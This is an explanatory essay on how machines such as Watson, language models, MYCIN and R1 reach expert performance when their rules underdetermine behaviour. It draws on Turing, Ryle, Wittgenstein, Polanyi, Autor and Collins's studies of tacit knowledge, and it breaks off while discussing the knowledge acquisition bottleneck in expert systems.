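# How machines reach expert performance when their rules do not determine what to do

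## What does it mean for rules to underdetermine performance?

A set of rules underdetermines behaviour when several different behaviours fit the rules equally well. For example, a cook can obey the instruction "add salt to taste" and still ruin the soup. Philosophers have long asked how people manage to act well on such instructions, and lawyers ask much the same about judges, since statutes often allow more than one verdict. More recently, the question has been asked about computers. Some now match or beat skilled people at tasks for which nobody has ever written adequate instructions, which is puzzling because a computer seems to have only rules to go on, since people wrote its program line by line. The specification of such a system is everything that people explicitly lay down about what it should do, including rules, goals, tests and written principles. Competent performance at these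 tasks requires something beyond the specification.

The philosopher and engineer Jason Millar and the legal scholar Ian Kerr give a well-known statement of the problem in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, first written for the 2012 We Robot conference. Their main example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, and their second is Google's driverless car. They argue that Watson's programmers can understand its code but cannot predict from it what the machine will answer. The code, which they call the rules on which Watson operates, therefore "underdetermines" its behaviour. Human experts are in a similar position because they cannot fully state what they do as rules, and sociologists of science call the unstated part tacit knowledge. Millar and Kerr conclude that Watson and the car achieve something like expertise by acting on rules that "underdetermine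 their success", and that a weak form of tacit knowledge supplies what the rules leave out.

### Unpredictable, yet fully determined

A machine's rules can settle its answers even when nobody can predict them, so the first step of this argument fails. The mathematician Alan Turing had a counterexample running decades earlier, a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds (Turing, 1950). He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Yet the program's rules fully determined its replies, and it always gave the same reply to the same number. Observers could not predict the replies because they did not have the program, and even someone who has the program may not have time to work through it. Turing thought philosophers overlook this second obstacle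 because they assume that whoever knows a fact instantly knows everything that follows from it. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had hurried his own calculations of what they would do.

Millar and Kerr trace part of Watson's unpredictability to its inputs, which "in principle" include the whole Internet, constantly changed by millions of people. The Watson that won on television had no access to the web during play. In *Building Watson*, the engineers' own account, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe a self-contained system that used encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and related web pages collected beforehand. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives the same account, and Computing Community Consortium (2011) explains that the human contestants had no Internet access either. The code, the stored text and the learned numbers for weighing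 evidence were therefore all in place before the match. Someone with a copy of all three could presumably have rerun the system and got the same answers, apart from any differences caused by timing across its 2,880 processor cores.

Whether Millar and Kerr are right depends on what "the rules" refers to. If it means the code alone, they are right, but only in the trivial sense that even a program that adds up a column of figures doesn't determine the total until somebody supplies the figures. If it means the code together with the data, the learned numbers, the clue and any random seed (the starting value from which a computer generates its "random" numbers), then only one output is possible.

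Watson's program determined its wrong answers as fully as its right ones. In the first match, it answered "What is Toronto?????" to a clue about a US city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero. The correct response was Chicago. The phrase about underdetermining *success* points towards a better claim than the one about code, namely that IBM's engineers had not specified in advance which answer was right.

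### One program, two answers

A program of two lines is enough to show how much code can leave open while staying perfectly predictable. Suppose a driver is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, and a machine must advise "go" or "wait" from a single number, the gap in seconds before the next car arrives. The program holds a list of past gaps, each with the decision that a human driver took. It finds the past gap nearest to the new one and returns the decision that went with it. Programmers call the method nearest neighbour, and in the language Python it looks like this:

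```
def advise(gap, cases):
    return min(cases, key=lambda c: abs(c[0] - gap))[1]
```

Now give it a gap of 5 seconds, first with a notebook of cases from Monday and then with one from Tuesday.

| Stored cases | Distance from 5 seconds | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: 3 seconds, wait; 6 seconds, go | 2 and 1 | go |
| Tuesday: 4 seconds, wait; 8 seconds, go | 1 and 3 | wait |

The program and the input are the same in both rows, but the answers are opposite. The notebooks do not contradict each other, since one careful driver with a steady habit could have produced all four entries. The code determines very little of the advice, but anybody who has the data can predict it, and even a child could work it out on paper. This differs from Turing's program, where nobody could predict the result even though the rules fully determined it.

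When the two notebooks are pooled, the new gap of 5 seconds is one second from both Tuesday's 4 (wait) and Monday's 6 (go). Python breaks the tie by taking whichever case comes first in the list, so the advice depends on the order in which somebody pasted the notebooks together, though no one decided that it should. When a machine must give an answer and its specification doesn't determine one, the answer will depend on some accidental detail of the implementation.

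### Learned numbers

Unlike nearest neighbour, which keeps its examples whole, most current systems condense them into adjustable numbers called parameters. A model is a function from inputs to outputs whose exact shape depends on its parameters. Training automatically adjusts the parameters, usually a little at a time, so that the outputs do better on an objective, a formula that measures how good or bad they are. For a model that sorts photographs, the objective might count its mistakes on pictures that people have already labelled.

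In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the outcomes of its actions instead of from labelled answers. It tries actions and receives a signal, such as a won game or a passed test, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. In 1950, Turing described a machine that learned from reward and punishment signals. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as really successful.

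A language model is a model that continues text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain it in terms of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them; the software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. With 50,000 tokens to draw from, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations only twenty tokens long. This looks like a machine whose behaviour really is open. Hydari and Iqbal's answer is that the drawing uses a pseudo-random number generator, so that the output *Y* is

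$$Y = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S),\, R\big)$$

where *S* is the text and other information the system has at that moment, *P* with its parameters θ gives the probabilities, *D* is the procedure for drawing tokens with its settings λ, and *R* is the state of the random number generator. Fix all of these, along with the numerical details of the hardware and software, and the same *Y* comes out every time.

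The proviso about numerical details matters in practice. In September 2025 Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, put one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a language model 1,000 times, with the software set always to take the highest-scoring token, which should remove all chance. The model produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Once He had made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of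 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise reports results that vary with numerical precision when the software always takes the top token. Other people's requests can therefore belong on the list of things that determine an answer, but nothing on that list resembles a decision that the rules left to the machine's judgement.

### Five relations under one word

"Underdetermined" always invites the question *by what?*, and writers on machine expertise have at least five answers in circulation.

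Instructions underdetermine skilled action because they leave open how to carry out each step with particular hands and materials, and what to do when something unforeseen happens. Millar and Kerr take their example from the sociologist Harry Collins, who watched scientists fail to reproduce an experiment from the published paper, and even from the laboratory notes. Turing's example is a traffic light. The rule is to stop at red and go at green, but a fault can make both show at once. Turing agreed that no rules of conduct could cover every situation, but he denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which are precepts that someone can have in mind and act on, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works ("if you pinch him he will squeak"). So a creature might lack complete rules of conduct and still be subject to complete laws of behaviour.

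Program code falls on the second side of Turing's distinction. Once the data and parameters are in place, the code describes what Watson will do, and Watson does not consult it as a cook consults a recipe. The data and parameters, which settle what the code leaves open, are stored on a disk where anyone with access can copy them. The analogy with human experts is weaker here. Millar and Kerr move from code that does not fix outputs by itself to tacit knowledge, which is what people need when their instructions run out. This step needs a further argument that learned parameters do for a machine what practice does for a scientist. They begin to make one by saying that human experts tell the machine when it has gone right or wrong and a learning algorithm adjusts to those verdicts, a process they call mentoring "of a sort". That may be correct, but it doesn't follow from anything about unpredictability.

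The rules of a game determine which moves are legal and who has won, but not which legal move to make. *Defining Rules*, a chapter of a game design textbook, illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. "Block an opponent who is about to win" is good advice that a programmer might build into a computer player, but it is not a rule, and a player can legally ignore it and lose. Tic-tac-toe is a special case because anyone patient enough to work through every continuation can derive the best moves from the rules alone, so a poor player lacks only calculation. A *Jeopardy!* player also needs facts that can't be derived from the rules, such as the name of an airport.

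Training examples do not settle cases that are not among them. A driver who goes at any gap above 4.5 seconds and a driver who waits for at least 5.5 both fit all four entries in the notebooks, but they disagree about the gap of 5. Engineers guard against this by testing a model on held-out data, which are examples they kept back from training. This rules out some models but can leave several that fit. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that a training procedure can yield models that score alike on held-out data and behave differently in use. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to extend its examples in one way rather than another. Philosophers know the same difficulty from "quus", an invented operation that agrees with addition on every sum anyone has worked out so far but differs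 on others.

An outcome signal carries less information than labelled examples do. Turing argued, as a rough limit, that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A thousand games, each marked only as won or lost, therefore supply at most a thousand bits of information about how to play.

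Legal theorists have the clearest terms for the fifth relation, between law and proper conduct. According to Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004), the law is determinate in a case when exactly one outcome is legally acceptable. *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* uses "indeterminate" only for the opposite extreme, where every imaginable result is consistent with the legal materials. Law is underdeterminate when it allows more than one result but not every result. For example, a statute that sets a prison term of two to five years rules out ten but does not choose between three and four. Unlike the tie between Monday's notebook and Tuesday's, this choice is left open on purpose, and the law appoints a judge to make it. The law also leaves open whether lawful conduct is any good, since a driver can break no law and still drive badly. The middle category matters a great deal for machines,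 because a specification that excludes the disastrous options and leaves several decent ones may be enough. A sceptic about judges may feel that it changes little in law, since the law does not pick the result in either case.

### What counts as expert-level performance

Millar and Kerr would call a robot an expert once strong evidence shows that it performs a clearly defined set of expert tasks consistently and that its average result is better than the average human expert's. People disagree about whether good results alone make a machine an expert, but this test has the advantage of being practical to run.

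The first two illustrations, however, do not keep to the definition's standard. The first is a machine that consistently beats the best human players of *Jeopardy!*, which is more than the definition requires. The second is a car whose safety record surpasses the average driver's by a margin that experts have agreed on beforehand. This is less than the definition requires, because the average includes drivers who are tired, drunk or newly licensed.

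The score a machine needs to match a human expert depends heavily on which human is chosen. Ferrucci and colleagues analysed nearly 2,000 past games of *Jeopardy!* and found that winners typically got to answer between 40 and 50 percent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 percent of those. Ken Jennings, one of Watson's two opponents, won 74 games in a row in 2004, answering 62 percent of the clues with 92 percent accuracy. A machine that answered 45 percent of the clues at the same accuracy would match a typical winner but fall well short of Jennings.

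A televised contest is not enough to show that a system performs consistently. Watson finished two matches with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. But Ferrucci and colleagues had themselves warned that a small number of games is not a statistically meaningful measure of how well the system answers questions, partly because a few large bets can decide the result. Evidence of consistency has to come from long runs of clues, with the betting left out.

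Expert-level performance means doing at least as well as human experts on a defined set of tasks, and anyone who claims it should say which experts and which tasks. A self-driving car that is safer than the average driver may save many lives, but it doesn't meet this standard because nobody has yet compared it with an expert driver.

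## Why do written instructions fall short of skilled practice?

A beginner who memorised everything an expert driver could write down about driving would still stall at the first junction. Nearly everyone accepts this, but there are different explanations for it, which are easy to confuse. One is a matter of logic, since applying an instruction takes skill that further instructions cannot supply. Another is that people know a great deal that they cannot put into words. Some sociologists add that part of the knowledge belongs to a group, and that newcomers pick it up only by spending time with its members.

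These explanations have different implications for machines. If the problem is logical, it should affect long division as much as driving, and any computer that can run a program has already overcome it. If the problem is access, computers should do well at tasks people can describe and badly at the rest, until someone finds a way to program them without a description. If the problem is social, a machine with excellent sensors and a huge memory could still go wrong because it does not live among the people who set the standard.

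### Ryle's regress

The best-known version of the logical explanation comes from a lecture the philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave in November 1945. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) attacked the view, which he called intellectualist, that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some truth or rule about what to do.

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person has first considered a suitable rule, and has done so intelligently.
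2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. Someone can think of the wrong rule, or of the right one too late.
3. By step 1, then, considering a rule intelligently requires considering an earlier rule about which rules to consider, and that requires another, without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of considerations before acting.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

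Ryle argued that a person can know the rules for a task and still do it badly. In his main example, a strong chess player tells a weak opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all on demand, but he may still play badly because the relevant maxim doesn't occur to him at the right moment or he can't see how it applies to the position. A further maxim about when to use the others wouldn't solve this, because he would also have to recognize when and how to apply that one.

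Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, points out that someone following an instruction manual must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If that knowledge also had to come from instructions, the reader would need a second manual to understand the first. People must therefore be able to exercise some skills without instructions.

On Ryle's account, practice comes first and people extract the rules from it later, as a cookbook writer does from the habits of good cooks. "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed," he wrote. Rules help learners, and skilled people who get stuck. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later based his criticism of hand-programmed AI on a similar view of skill. Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how to do something is a separate type of knowledge from knowing facts, and Snowdon questions the distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing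 That*, a later address with the same title as Ryle's. The regress argument requires only the more modest claim that consulting rules has to stop somewhere.

In a computer, the regress stops at the circuits. When a processor reaches an instruction to add two numbers, it adds them, and no part of the machine has to judge whether the instruction is relevant or work out how to obey it. The regress therefore gives no reason to think that a mechanism can't act correctly, even one built entirely from hand-written rules. Ryle allowed that drill can produce perfect performances in a recruit or a circus seal. He thought drill differed from skill because a skilled person can notice and correct mistakes, so he might have refused to call an adding machine intelligent, but he had no argument that it would add incorrectly.

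The regress also does not rule out machines that store facts and maxims internally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* makes a parallel point about people. Ryle denied that intelligence requires special inner acts of considering truths, but his denial can't serve as an argument against inner states of grasping them. The regress can't explain why engineers had calculators decades before they had driverless cars either, because it applies to both arithmetic and driving.

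### Where interpretation ends

Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a related conclusion by asking what connects a rule with the actions that count as following it. In section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write number series and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the series "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help, because the pupil has understood the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", which also fits those examples.

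The obvious remedy is to explain what "+2" means. Wittgenstein thought this could not be the whole answer, and his reasoning up to section 201 comes to this:

1. A learner can take any expression of a rule in more than one way.
2. To interpret a rule is to replace one expression of it with another, for instance "+2" with "write the next number but one".
3. A learner can take the new expression in more than one way as well, so interpretations alone never settle what to do.
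4. If nothing but interpretation connected rules with actions, every action would both fit and break every rule, and it would make no sense to speak of following one.
5. People do follow rules, and break them. They must therefore have a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and they show it in what they do from case to case.

Johannessen, in *The Paradox in PU § 201*, reads that section of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* as an attack on the idea that people must always interpret words between hearing and using them. He also reports that most Wittgenstein scholars rejected Saul Kripke's more sceptical reading. Training in a custom takes the place of interpretation. Walkers go the way a signpost points because they learned to react to signposts like that, and because there is a regular practice of using them. If someone keeps asking a walker to justify this, the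 walker soon runs out of reasons and can only answer, "This is simply what I do."

Whether an instruction fully determines what to do depends partly on who receives it. In section 189 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that the order "add 3" completely determines every step for people who have had the same training and all take the same step at the same point. Similarly, "add salt to taste" leaves a beginner guessing, but two cooks who trained in the same kitchen may add nearly the same amount.

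An engineer can build a program that adds 2 to numbers below 1000 and 4 to numbers from 1000 on as easily as one that always adds 2. The program runs without a fault, and its code completely determines what it will write. When it writes 1004 after 1000, that is a mistake only because of what people use "+2" to mean, and not because of anything in its circuits. On this view, a machine can give the right answer every time, but what makes the answer right is what a community of people does, which lies outside the machine.

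Wittgenstein also noticed that people who say a machine's movements are fixed in advance are often thinking of a drawing of the machine. The parts in the drawing can move in only one way, but real parts can bend, break or melt. A modern example is the language model that gave different answers to the same prompt about Richard Feynman, although on paper its arithmetic allowed only one answer.

### Knowing more than we can tell

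The explanation from access gives a reason to expect some tasks to be harder to program than others, which neither philosopher's argument does. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summarised it in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." People recognise a familiar face among thousands but can't say how. A thorough course in the theory of the motor car does not replace a driver's skill, and knowing one's own body is quite different from knowing physiology. How much people can explain varies from task to task. Most adults can write out the whole procedure for long division but can say almost nothing about how they tell two sisters apart.

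The economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. In conventional programming, a programmer has to understand every step of a task before writing it down for the machine, so nobody can program a process that nobody explicitly understands. Autor calls a task "routine" if it follows an exhaustive set of known rules, as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work do, however much training it takes.

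Computers leave two very different groups of tasks to people. Managers and professionals do what Autor calls abstract work, which requires problem-solving, intuition and persuasion. Cleaners, cooks and home health aides do manual work, which requires adapting to a situation, recognising objects and dealing with people face to face. Abstract work mostly pays well and manual work mostly pays badly, so Autor expected computers to reduce the number of middle-paying jobs.

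The employment figures fit this. Four middle-skill groups (sales staff, office workers, production workers and machine operatives) made up 60 percent of US employment in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Middle-wage jobs also fell as a share of employment in all 16 European countries that Autor compared between 1993 and 2010. But these figures cannot establish the cause. Autor lists foreign trade, offshoring, weaker unions and a less effective minimum wage among the other influences, and says it is hard to isolate any one of them. Engineering provides stronger evidence for Polanyi's paradox, because it is possible to see what programmers tried and where they got stuck.

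Autor describes two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the job no longer requires tacit skill. Robots fit windscreens on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but human technicians replace the windscreens that later crack. Engineers can also have the machine learn from examples. If a programmer defines a chair as a thing with legs, a seat and a back, the definition misses chairs without backs, but making the back optional means it also includes tables. Training the machine on labelled pictures avoids this problem because nobody has to define a chair.

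In 2014 Autor found the results of machine learning inconsistent. He listed writing a persuasive paragraph and identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse among the things that people understand only tacitly. Machines trained on examples now write persuasive paragraphs and name birds from photographs. *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, Autor's 2022 survey, has the subtitle "From Unbridled Enthusiasm to Qualified Optimism to Vast Uncertainty". This history supports quite well the explanation that the obstacle was people's inability to describe their skills. If so, the obstacle should have lasted as long as programming required a description and given way once machines could learn without one, which is roughly what happened.

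Autor goes further than this evidence when he writes that learning machines are "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply". A model that labels every chair correctly may not have learned any rule that people use, because two systems can label every picture the same way by different methods. Ryle had already objected to crediting a good but untheoretical chess player with "implicit" knowledge of maxims that the player has never formulated and might not recognise. To get the right answers, the machine has to match people's verdicts, which it can do whether or not people reach them by following hidden rules.

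### Copying a laser

Harry Collins, the sociologist from whom Millar and Kerr took their example, studied what happens when skilled people try to learn from other skilled people's written instructions. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced the spread of a new kind of gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. At the higher gas pressures physicists wanted, the electricity tended to jump across in an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 with very short pulses fired across the length of the laser, and announced the result early in 1970. The device was fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

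In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins mapped twelve main transfers of information between laboratories, and in four of them somebody had gone to work at the other laboratory for a time.

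Part of what the visitors learned was surprisingly simple. In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a builder who has only the circuit diagram, which shows a capacitor connected to the top electrode. The capacitor is big and heavy, so the builder naturally stands it on the bench, which makes the connecting lead too long. A long lead has high inductance, meaning it resists rapid changes in current, so the laser does not work. Anyone who had seen a working model would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

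Written information could also mislead by being too exact. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard found it too difficult. Another British group shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

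The study leaves open whether someone could have written adequate instructions, since the laboratories were competing and some scientists deliberately withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Even the successful builders did not fully understand their machines, and one had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. A later article was unusually detailed, with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, and an American group had begun to build from it when Collins was writing. They started by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins did not rule out success from print alone, and he admitted that a new field with visible apparatus suited his argument unusually well.

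Secrecy is a weaker explanation for why middlemen failed. Respondents described two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both failed. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, adds that even a successful builder who seemed to be talking freely was unlikely to pass on the skill without extended contact. The learners could not tell whether they had acquired it until they tried to build a laser. Two cases are not many, but they are what one would expect if visits transmitted more than a list of facts.

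### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In the laser study, "tacit" covered too many different things: secrets, details that nobody had thought to mention, and abilities that nobody knew how to describe. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorted them by what keeps people from writing them down.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if they made the effort, but don't, perhaps because they want to keep an advantage or don't realise what the other person is missing. The length of the capacitor lead is an example, since the article could have given it in one sentence. Collins also studied Western laboratories that had struggled for years to repeat Russian measurements of the "quality factor" of sapphire, which indicates how slowly vibrations in a crystal die away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) stresses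 personal contact but also suggests that a small addition to experimental reports could help others to reproduce the results. For machines, relational knowledge is an ordinary engineering problem. Somebody has to notice what is missing and put it into the program or the training data, which may be slow and expensive.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, and the standard example is riding a bicycle. Riders can't say how they stay up, but Collins grants that scientists could in principle find out and state it. Some of the physics is already in textbooks. A rider going round a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* has to lean over at an angle θ from the vertical, where, to a good approximation,

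$$\tan\theta = \frac{v^2}{gr}$$

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second on a bend with a 10-metre radius, the angle is about 14 degrees. If the bend tightens to 5 metres, it is about 27 degrees. A child on a first bicycle can do nothing with this formula, because working it out takes far longer than falling over. A computer with a tilt sensor and a motor can recalculate it hundreds of times a second. Somatic knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work, so it sets no limit on what engineers can build into a machine with different hardware. Collins thinks the human case is not mysterious either. Collins has compared people who act without explicit rules to his cat, which hunts without knowing any rules about hunting.

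Collective tacit knowledge is located in a society, and the main example is the use of language. An English speaker knows when "How are you?" is a real question and when it is only a greeting, which depends on the place, the decade and the relationship between the speakers. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins sees individuals as parasites on knowledge that the society holds. If this is right, building a better body or discovering more physics would not give a machine the knowledge. It would have to draw on the life of the society in some way. Collins and his critics disagree about whether a machine can do that by reading what people have written or must take part as they do.

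The boundaries between these kinds of knowledge are less clear than their names suggest. According to Taber, Collins counts the craft knowledge that limits the spread of laboratory procedures as collective. Some of it may be, such as a shared sense of when a measurement is good enough. But whether a capacitor lead is too long doesn't depend on the society, and a short written note could have told the builder that it was.

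### Could someone write it all down?

A critic might accept all these cases and still say that somebody could, in principle, state everything the skilled person knows. Collins concedes this for the bicycle. Ryle made a similar concession about skill in general, writing that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed.

The concession does not weaken Ryle's argument, because an explanation of a skill may not be an instruction that a learner can use. The formula for leaning into a bend explains what cyclists do but doesn't help beginners keep their balance. The critic's point matters much more for machines, since a computer can act directly on a description that no person could follow. People's inability to put bodily skills into words therefore limits how they can teach each other, but it doesn't show that machines can't have those skills.

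The critic's claim also becomes trivial if a file of learned parameters counts as a statement of the knowledge, because every trained model then already contains a full statement of what it can do, in a form that nobody can read. The claim is more interesting if it means that people could write the skill down as rules for what to do in particular kinds of situation. How closely such rules can match the skill is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how much of human judgement written criteria capture.

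The claim that written instructions can capture a skill completely is weakest for collective knowledge, such as how a community uses its symbols and words. In 1974, Collins gave the example of the letter *x* in algebra. It means the same in chalk as in print, and the same on Tuesday as on Monday, although an italic or capital *X* sometimes means something different. The *x* in "*x* = 5*y*" is the same as the *x* in "5*y* = *x*", but not the same as the *x* in "*x* = 5*z*" unless *y* and *z* are equal. A list of such rules would grow into a record of every past use of the letter, which can't guide the next use. Similarly, a complete account of English could not cover a slang word invented after the account was finished. The word's correct use will be whatever its speakers settle on, so nobody can write it down before they do.

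## How far did hand-written rules get?

The most direct way to find out how much of a skill people can write down is to write down as much as possible and have a computer apply it. In the 1970s, researchers did this with expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules obtained by questioning specialists. An expert system keeps its rules separate from the code that applies them, so people can add a rule without rewriting the program. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) contrasts this with an ordinary payroll program, which contains a good deal of knowledge about tax but usually can't answer a hypothetical question, such as how much two more deductions would save.

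Some of these programs did surprisingly well at tasks that take a specialist years to learn, though one might expect them to fail given Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell.

### A rule from MYCIN

MYCIN, which a Stanford group began in 1972, advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, describe how it stored medical knowledge as if-then rules, of which it eventually had several hundred. In plain English, a well-known one is:

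> If the organism is gram-positive (it keeps a certain dye), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. It records a specialist's judgement, and nobody had to measure how often such organisms turn out to be streptococci. To apply the rule, MYCIN multiplied its factor by that of the least certain condition. Suppose that a doctor is sure about the dye and the shape but only 0.8 certain about the chains. The rule then supports streptococcus to degree 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If another rule supports the same conclusion to degree 0.4, MYCIN combined the two positive factors by the formula

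$$c = c_1 + c_2(1 - c_1)$$

which gives 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74. The order of the rules makes no difference. However, the formula treats them as separate pieces of evidence, so two rules that rest on the same underlying fact will push the total too high.

MYCIN found the relevant rules by working backwards from what it needed to establish:

1. It began with the goal of finding out which organisms needed treatment.
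2. It looked up the rules that could identify an organism, such as the streptococcus rule.
3. It treated each condition of those rules as a new goal and looked for rules that could establish it.
4. When no rule could settle a condition, it asked the doctor.
5. It combined the certainty factors and chose drugs to cover the likely organisms, allowing for things like allergies.

In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, which dates from June 1978, the doctor simply types answers to a series of questions.

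A doctor who wondered about a piece of advice could ask to see the rules behind it, but the program usually could not give the medical reasons for a rule. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, examined this problem in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, using the example of a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. The rule exists because the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor has to know this reason to judge when to break the rule, such as when a child has an infection that could be fatal without the drug.

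### The meningitis trial

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added to these prescriptions the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

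| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
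| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's approval rate was 65 percent, while the faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent. Three of the five specialists were qualified to serve as evaluators themselves. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. MYCIN failed one case because it prescribed penicillin alone. Four of the eight evaluators had chosen the same treatment, but the other four wanted a second drug as well.

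The trial supports the claim that MYCIN did about as well as Stanford's specialists on this task. It doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the best of them, since the difference was two ratings out of 80 and there were only ten cases. Yu and colleagues credit the result partly to thoroughness, since the program never left out a rare disease once someone had entered it. For example, one patient with tuberculous meningitis had a week of headaches before admission, a subtle clue that MYCIN took into account. Five of the human prescriptions for a tuberculous case contained no effective drug.

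People still did an important part of the work. Before MYCIN could apply its rules, a trained person had to examine the patient, recognise signs such as a rash, and decide which findings to put in the summary.

### Configuring computers

Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX-11/780 computer with so many options that most orders were one of a kind. Customers left out essential parts or picked parts that didn't work together, so employees called technical editors had to correct each order and work out where everything went. A typical system had about 90 components. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, many attempts to automate the job had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University tried an expert system. He called it R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON.

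McDermott's *The Formative Years* reports that a typical configuration took R1 about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways forward at each. R1 seldom had to backtrack, because its rules usually picked out an acceptable next step. When several rules applied, it generally preferred the one that matched more details of the situation.

Digital tested R1 in late 1979 on its 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details that human configurers didn't normally work out. The experts thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses.

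R1 did less well in regular use. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes. Two of these, errors in the data people gave R1 and confusion by the person complaining, were not caused by R1. That leaves roughly 24 percent of orders with a real fault in the rules or the component descriptions, whereas people at Digital had expected at most 10 percent. Fifty orders had been too few to reveal how much was missing. The program improved, and by 1986 it had reportedly processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy.

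### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems found that getting knowledge out of people and into the program was the slowest part of the work, and they called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. R1's first version had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken about twice as many rules as the basic task.

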